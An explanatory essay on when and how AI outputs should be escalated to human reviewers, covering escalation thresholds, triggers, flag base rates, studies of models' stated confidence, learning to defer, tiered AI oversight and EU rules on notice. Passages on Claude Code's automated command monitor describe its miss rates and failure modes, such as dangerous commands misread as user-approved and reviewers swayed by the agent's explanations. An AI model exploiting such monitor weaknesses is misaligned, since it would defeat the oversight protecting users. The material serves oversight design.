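The office could also estimate the catch rate without planting errors, by having two people check the same letters separately. Suppose Ana finds 40 errors and Ben finds 30, including 24 that Ana also found. Ana caught 24 of Ben's 30, so her catch rate seems to be 80 percent, and the letters probably contain about 50 errors (40 ÷ 0.8).

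This calculation assumes that an error that is hard for Ben to catch is no harder than usual for Ana, which is often false. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers refused 143 commands and the software blocked 937, including 137 of those the testers refused. From these figures, the calculation would estimate that there were 978 dangerous commands and that 35 escaped both checks. There were actually 1,053, and 110 escaped both. Two AI reviewers built on the same model would probably share more blind spots than a person and a program do, so their agreement would be even less reassuring.

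A manager whose performance is judged by the catch rate shouldn't write the planted errors. That manager would have a reason to choose easy ones, and the office could end up with a score as inflated as the Board's.

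## When should an output be escalated, and who can ask for it?

An organisation should escalate an output when the next level of review would prevent more expected loss than it costs. This requires estimating how likely the output is to be wrong, and AI systems often estimate this poorly for their own work. Courts avoid part of the problem because a party that is refused something can complain to a judge, but a person affected by an AI output may not know that it exists.

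### The escalation rule

Suppose a caseworker at the benefits office has read an AI-drafted refusal and thinks there is a 5 percent chance that it is wrong. A wrong refusal would cost the claimant £2,000. A supervisor would recognise 60 percent of such errors, and the supervisor's time would cost £15. Escalating averts an expected loss of £60 (0.05 × £2,000 × 0.6), so it is worth the £15. If the same doubt concerned a £100 deduction, escalating would avert only £3 and would not be worth it.

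The rule can also be written as a confidence threshold. If c is the cost of the next review, L is the loss and d is the next reviewer's catch rate, the caseworker should escalate when their confidence in the output is below:

1 − c ÷ (d × L)

The threshold is 98.75 percent for the refusal and 75 percent for the deduction. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) derive a simpler version, 1 − c ÷ L, for an AI system that can either act or ask a person. Their version assumes that the person is always right. The thresholds would then rise to 99.25 and 85 percent, because there is more to gain from asking.

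### Four triggers

Nobody can do this calculation for every output, so organisations use triggers, which are simple signs that escalating is probably worthwhile.

| Trigger | Example at the benefits office | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes | The decision could cost someone their home | Those in outputs that look minor |
| Uncertainty | The AI system reports low confidence in its draft | Those the system is confident about |
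| Disagreement | Two caseworkers reach different decisions | Those both caseworkers make |
| Complaint | A claimant says the office ignored an eviction notice | Those nobody notices or challenges |

A trigger based on stakes escalates an output even if nobody doubts it. That makes it the best choice when the possible loss is severe, but it also escalates many correct outputs. Detecting disagreement normally takes two reviews. Having the AI system answer several times and comparing the answers takes less work, though a system with a fixed misconception may repeat the same mistake. A complaint can supply a fact that nobody in the office has. The office needs several triggers, and it shouldn't rely on people to ask for escalation, since even lawyers in Utah rarely requested extra discovery.

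### When 7 percent of the flags are right

Suppose an AI system produces a million outputs, of which 0.1 percent are harmful. A screening program flags 80 percent of the harmful outputs and 1 percent of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,790 | 989,210 | 1,000,000 |

Only about 7 percent of the flags are right. Harmless outputs are so much more common that a small error rate on them produces most of the flags. If 1 percent of the outputs were harmful, about 45 percent of the same program's flags would be right.

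A flag that is usually wrong can still be worth following. If each harmful output costs £1,000 and a reviewer recognises 60 percent of them, reviewing one flagged output prevents an expected loss of about £44.

The number of flags also determines how many reviewers the next level needs. At ten minutes each, 10,790 flags take about 1,800 hours to review. If the million outputs are one week's work and each reviewer can spend 30 hours on flags, the organisation needs 60 reviewers. With only 20 reviewers, it could check 3,600 flags. If it picked those at random, they would include about 267 harmful outputs, so reviewers would see about 27 percent of all harmful outputs instead of the 80 percent the program flagged.

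With so few reviewers, a program that detects fewer harmful outputs can protect more people. Suppose a stricter setting flags 50 percent of harmful outputs and 0.1 percent of harmless ones. It would raise about 1,500 flags, which 20 reviewers could read in less than half their time, so all 500 harmful outputs it flags would reach a reviewer. The organisation should therefore work out how many flags its reviewers can read, allowing for the effect of fatigue on their attention, before it chooses the setting.

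An escalation policy also has to cover flagged outputs that nobody has time to read. Releasing them makes the flags useless, but holding them back mostly delays harmless outputs. Ranking the flags helps reviewers use their limited time. In the benchmark from *Risk Is Not Review Value*, ranking by what a reviewer could fix, as well as by risk, left fewer wrong answers uncorrected at every review budget tested. With enough time to review 40 percent of the answers, the share of wrong answers left uncorrected fell from 70 to 56 percent.

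### Is stated confidence a usable trigger?

An AI system abstains when it withholds an answer because its confidence is below a threshold. The case then goes to a person. The easiest way to get a confidence score is to prompt the model for one.

Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, tested this on eleven small models and two sets of multiple-choice questions. The typical stated confidence was 80 to 100 percent for every combination of model and question set, but accuracy ranged from 22 to 92 percent.

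A trigger can work with inflated scores as long as wrong answers get lower scores than right ones. Shen measured this by the chance that a random right answer has a higher score than a random wrong one, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 50 percent. The best result was about 66 percent, and many models did little better than guessing. Adjusting the scores to match actual accuracy doesn't help separate right answers from wrong ones. If a model is right 70 percent of the time when it reports 95, a company can relabel the score as 70, but the trigger will still escalate the same answers first.

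Shen then looked for thresholds that would keep the error rate among unescalated answers below 20 percent, with 95 percent confidence. Only three of the 22 combinations had one. The largest Qwen2.5 model tested could answer 99.8 percent of school science questions without escalation. On questions built around common misconceptions, it could answer only 43.6 percent, and 14.2 percent of those answers were wrong. No combination had a threshold for a 10 percent limit, partly because Shen set the thresholds using only 200 questions per set, too few for such a strict guarantee.

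Larger models can misjudge their accuracy too. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models real decisions to predict, such as whether a lender approved a loan or a guest cancelled a hotel booking. Each model then chose whether to act on its prediction or escalate. These choices suggest that the models overestimated their accuracy in 66 percent of the 304 combinations of model and condition.

The models also differed greatly in how cautious they were. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini escalated half of the time when its information was about 53 percent accurate, while the smaller GPT-5-nano escalated just as often at 91 percent accuracy. A company that replaced one with the other could overwhelm its reviewers, or leave them with almost nothing to do, even if it kept the same instructions.

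DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told the models that a wrong answer was four times as bad as escalating, which meant they should escalate when their chance of being right was below 75 percent. With this information and more time to reason, GPT-5-mini made the right choice 87 percent of the time, up from 65 percent. A small model they trained on worked examples of the rule was almost always right when the prompt included an accuracy figure. Without one, it made up its own estimates and was right about 84 percent of the time.

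These models are weaker than the best ones available in late 2026, which may estimate their own accuracy better. Still, an organisation shouldn't use a model's stated confidence as its only trigger for escalation unless it has tested that measure on its own cases. A model can learn the escalation rule, but the accuracy figure should come from elsewhere, such as random checks of past outputs. *LoMASA* (2026) describes an AI sales-quote assistant that uses the probabilities the model assigns to its possible answers instead of its stated confidence. The assistant sets its thresholds to meet a target error rate, and the final stage is a person.

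### Deferring when reviewers are busy

A fixed threshold does not adjust for how much work is already waiting. In the approach called learning to defer, a system learns from past cases which new ones to hand to a person, and some versions also limit the person's workload. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) counts the delay that an escalated case causes among the drawbacks of escalating it.

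Suppose a review costs £5, each hour that a case waits costs £1, and an uncorrected error costs £100. One supervisor, who never makes mistakes, clears one case an hour. If nobody is waiting, escalating costs £6, so it is worthwhile when the chance of error is above 6 percent. If 20 cases are waiting, the new one will take 21 hours, and the threshold rises to 26 percent. (This leaves out the effect on cases that arrive later, which the full method includes.)

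The system learns whether an answer was right only if it escalates that answer. If it stops escalating one kind of answer too early, it gets no feedback that could correct the mistake. Saketos and colleagues therefore have it use the lowest accuracy that is still plausible given the reviews so far. Unfamiliar kinds of answer go to a person until there is enough evidence to trust them. In a test with medical exam questions, accounting for the queue lowered costs when cases piled up and made no difference when the experts could clear each case immediately.

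*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) sets a minimum and a maximum share of cases for people to review, and accounts for changes in their accuracy as their workload grows.

A threshold that changes with the length of the queue uses reviewers efficiently but can treat people unequally. In the example above, a claimant whose refusal had a 10 percent chance of being wrong would get a supervisor's attention on a quiet day but not on a busy one. When an error could lead to someone losing their home, the office should keep the threshold fixed and bring in another supervisor.

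### AI reviewers before human ones

An organisation can reduce the false alarms that reach people by adding another AI check. In Claude Code's automated check on commands, a fast filter that leans towards blocking looks at each command that isn't plainly safe, and a slower AI stage reasons about the ones the filter blocks. Anthropic reports that the filter alone blocked 8.5 percent of harmless commands and missed 6.6 percent of dangerous ones. Adding the second stage cut false alarms to 0.4 percent but raised misses to 17 percent.

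At those rates, the million outputs in the earlier example would produce about 85,800 flags after the first stage and 4,800 after both. The second stage would raise the number of missed harmful outputs from 66 to 170. To catch the extra 104, people would have to read another 81,000 flagged outputs, or about 130 hours of reading for each harmful one. That is probably too long to spend on catching a mistaken deduction, but not on catching a catastrophic error. The miss rates are rough because they come from only 52 dangerous commands.

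Claude Code normally responds to a block by looking for a safer approach, so a single false alarm does little harm. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it stops and prompts the user. If no one is there to respond, the session ends. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but misclassified it as something the user had agreed to. Whether the user agreed is a good question to escalate, because the user can answer it in seconds. Anthropic says the check is designed never to approve some actions, such as sending secrets outside the company.

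*Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for medical questions that has more levels. First, up to three AI agents with roles such as nurse or physician assess a case. Each rates the risk, states its confidence and says whether to escalate. Any one of them can refer the case to a second tier of up to two agents, which can accept it or send it back. The third tier has a single expert agent, and the system can also request a human doctor.

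The system outperformed the other methods on four of five safety benchmarks, by up to 8.2 percentage points. In one comparison, it cost about six times as much as asking a single model directly and took about five times as long. AI models graded the answers on two of the benchmarks, so the results are modest evidence that the system would make care safer.

Removing the lowest tier did the most damage, and putting the strongest models in that tier alone worked almost as well as using them in every tier. If the first reviewers overlook a problem, the experts never see the case. An office that puts all its best people at the top of the escalation path may therefore be making a mistake.

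The system's requests for a human doctor came with higher stated confidence. The score measures an agent's confidence in its risk rating, and high confidence that a case is dangerous is a good reason to involve a person, so this result is less surprising than Kim and colleagues suggest. Most of the very confident requests concerned cases rated high or critical risk, and a trigger based only on low confidence would have missed them.

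Six doctors then assessed the system on 20 triage cases. They agreed moderately on whether human oversight had been necessary (a reliability score of 0.61 out of 1), much less on whether the final recommendation was appropriate (0.26), and not at all on whether the system had dealt with the safety risks (−0.10). Doctors' feedback raised the system's accuracy from 40 to 60 percent, which would be only four more correct answers if those figures cover all 20 cases.

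### People who don't know they were refused

Megen Duffy could ask a judge to intervene because she knew that the Kansas hospital had refused her request for records. A job applicant whom an AI system removes from a shortlist may know only that nobody called. If escalation depends on a complaint, people in that position can't ask for it until someone tells them about the decision.

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers to make sure people know when they are dealing directly with an AI system, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). This helps someone talking to a chatbot, but not a loan applicant scored by a system in the background. Article 26(11) of the Act covers many such cases by requiring organisations to tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them. Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the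 EU reached provisional agreement* reports that a deal in May 2026 set fixed starting dates for this requirement. According to Data Protection Report (2026), the Act's oversight duties have the same postponed dates, which begin in December 2027.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, already limits decisions that a computer makes alone and that seriously affect someone. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers' interests in Brussels, describes the article as a general ban. Where the law allows exceptions, people can usually contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

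The European Commission has proposed loosening this. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, says the proposal would turn a ban with exceptions into a permission with conditions, and fears that human intervention would become a formality. EDRi is an advocacy group, but its fear is reasonable given how rarely people stopped dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. The proposal isn't law yet. The member states settled their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), and negotiations come next (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*).

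A notice is most useful if it gives reasons. George Eldridge could dispute the agency's finding about his back because the agency had told him by letter why it thought his disability had ended. A notice that said only "Our system has declined your application" would have given him nothing to dispute. The notice should also say how to reach a person who can change the decision, and by what date.

### Who complains

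Even with good notices, some people are much more likely to complain than others. Suppose the benefits office wrongly refuses 500 people who have help from an advice centre and 500 who don't. If 40 percent of the first group and 5 percent of the second complain, the office receives 200 complaints from the first and 25 from the second. If it assigned reviewers' time in proportion to complaints, 89 percent would go to people with help, although both groups had the same number of wrong refusals. The office would also hear little about mistaken overpayments, since people rarely complain about those.

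The office can correct for this by checking a random sample of unchallenged refusals and comparing their error rate with that of challenged ones. It can also make complaining easier by accepting complaints by phone, from relatives or in other languages. If a complaint reveals a faulty rule, the office should reopen every case it affected, including those of people who did not complain.

It could also provide someone to argue against the AI output, as an opponent does in a court case. For a random sample of serious refusals, one caseworker would argue the claimant's side before a supervisor decides, whether or not the claimant had complained. No one has tested this on benefit decisions, and the nearest evidence is mixed. In the study by Kim and colleagues, having AI agents debate each other was the second-best method on two of the five benchmarks with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but on another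 it did worse than asking the model directly.

### Does escalation add scrutiny?

Escalation can move responsibility upward without anyone checking the output more carefully. A caseworker passes on a doubtful refusal because the supervisor will check it, and the supervisor signs it because an experienced caseworker has already read it. The file shows two approvals, but the claimant is no better protected against a wrong refusal. Gaube and colleagues warn that oversight creates an illusion of control when people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to do so.

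The office can measure whether this is happening by rechecking a random sample of escalated refusals. If 7 percent are wrong and supervisors change only 1 percent, the second level is adding little. Three rules would make that less likely.

One named person should decide each escalated case, with the authority to change the output and enough time to read the file. Jarmak recommends assigning responsibility only where someone has control. Naming a supervisor who has 90 seconds for each case determines in advance who will be blamed, without giving that person control.

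The decider should record specific reasons. A note saying "Refusal correct" would fit any file, like the boilerplate objections that judges reject in discovery. It would be even better if supervisors formed their own view before reading the caseworker's. The AI reviewer that checks Claude Code's commands isn't given Claude's explanations or the results of earlier commands, and it performed worse on dangerous actions when Anthropic included them. A persuasive note could easily sway a human reviewer too.

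The action should also wait for the decision. Jarmak distinguishes a gate that stops an action from an advisory review, which can record a rejection while the action goes ahead. For a suspension of benefits, waiting means payments continue. Justice Powell expected almost everyone to ask for a hearing on those terms, so the office would need enough supervisors to meet a short deadline. Payments should continue even if the deadline passes, because otherwise a supervisor could approve a suspension by doing nothing. For a new claim, waiting leaves the claimant without money, so the office could make a provisional payment until someone decides.
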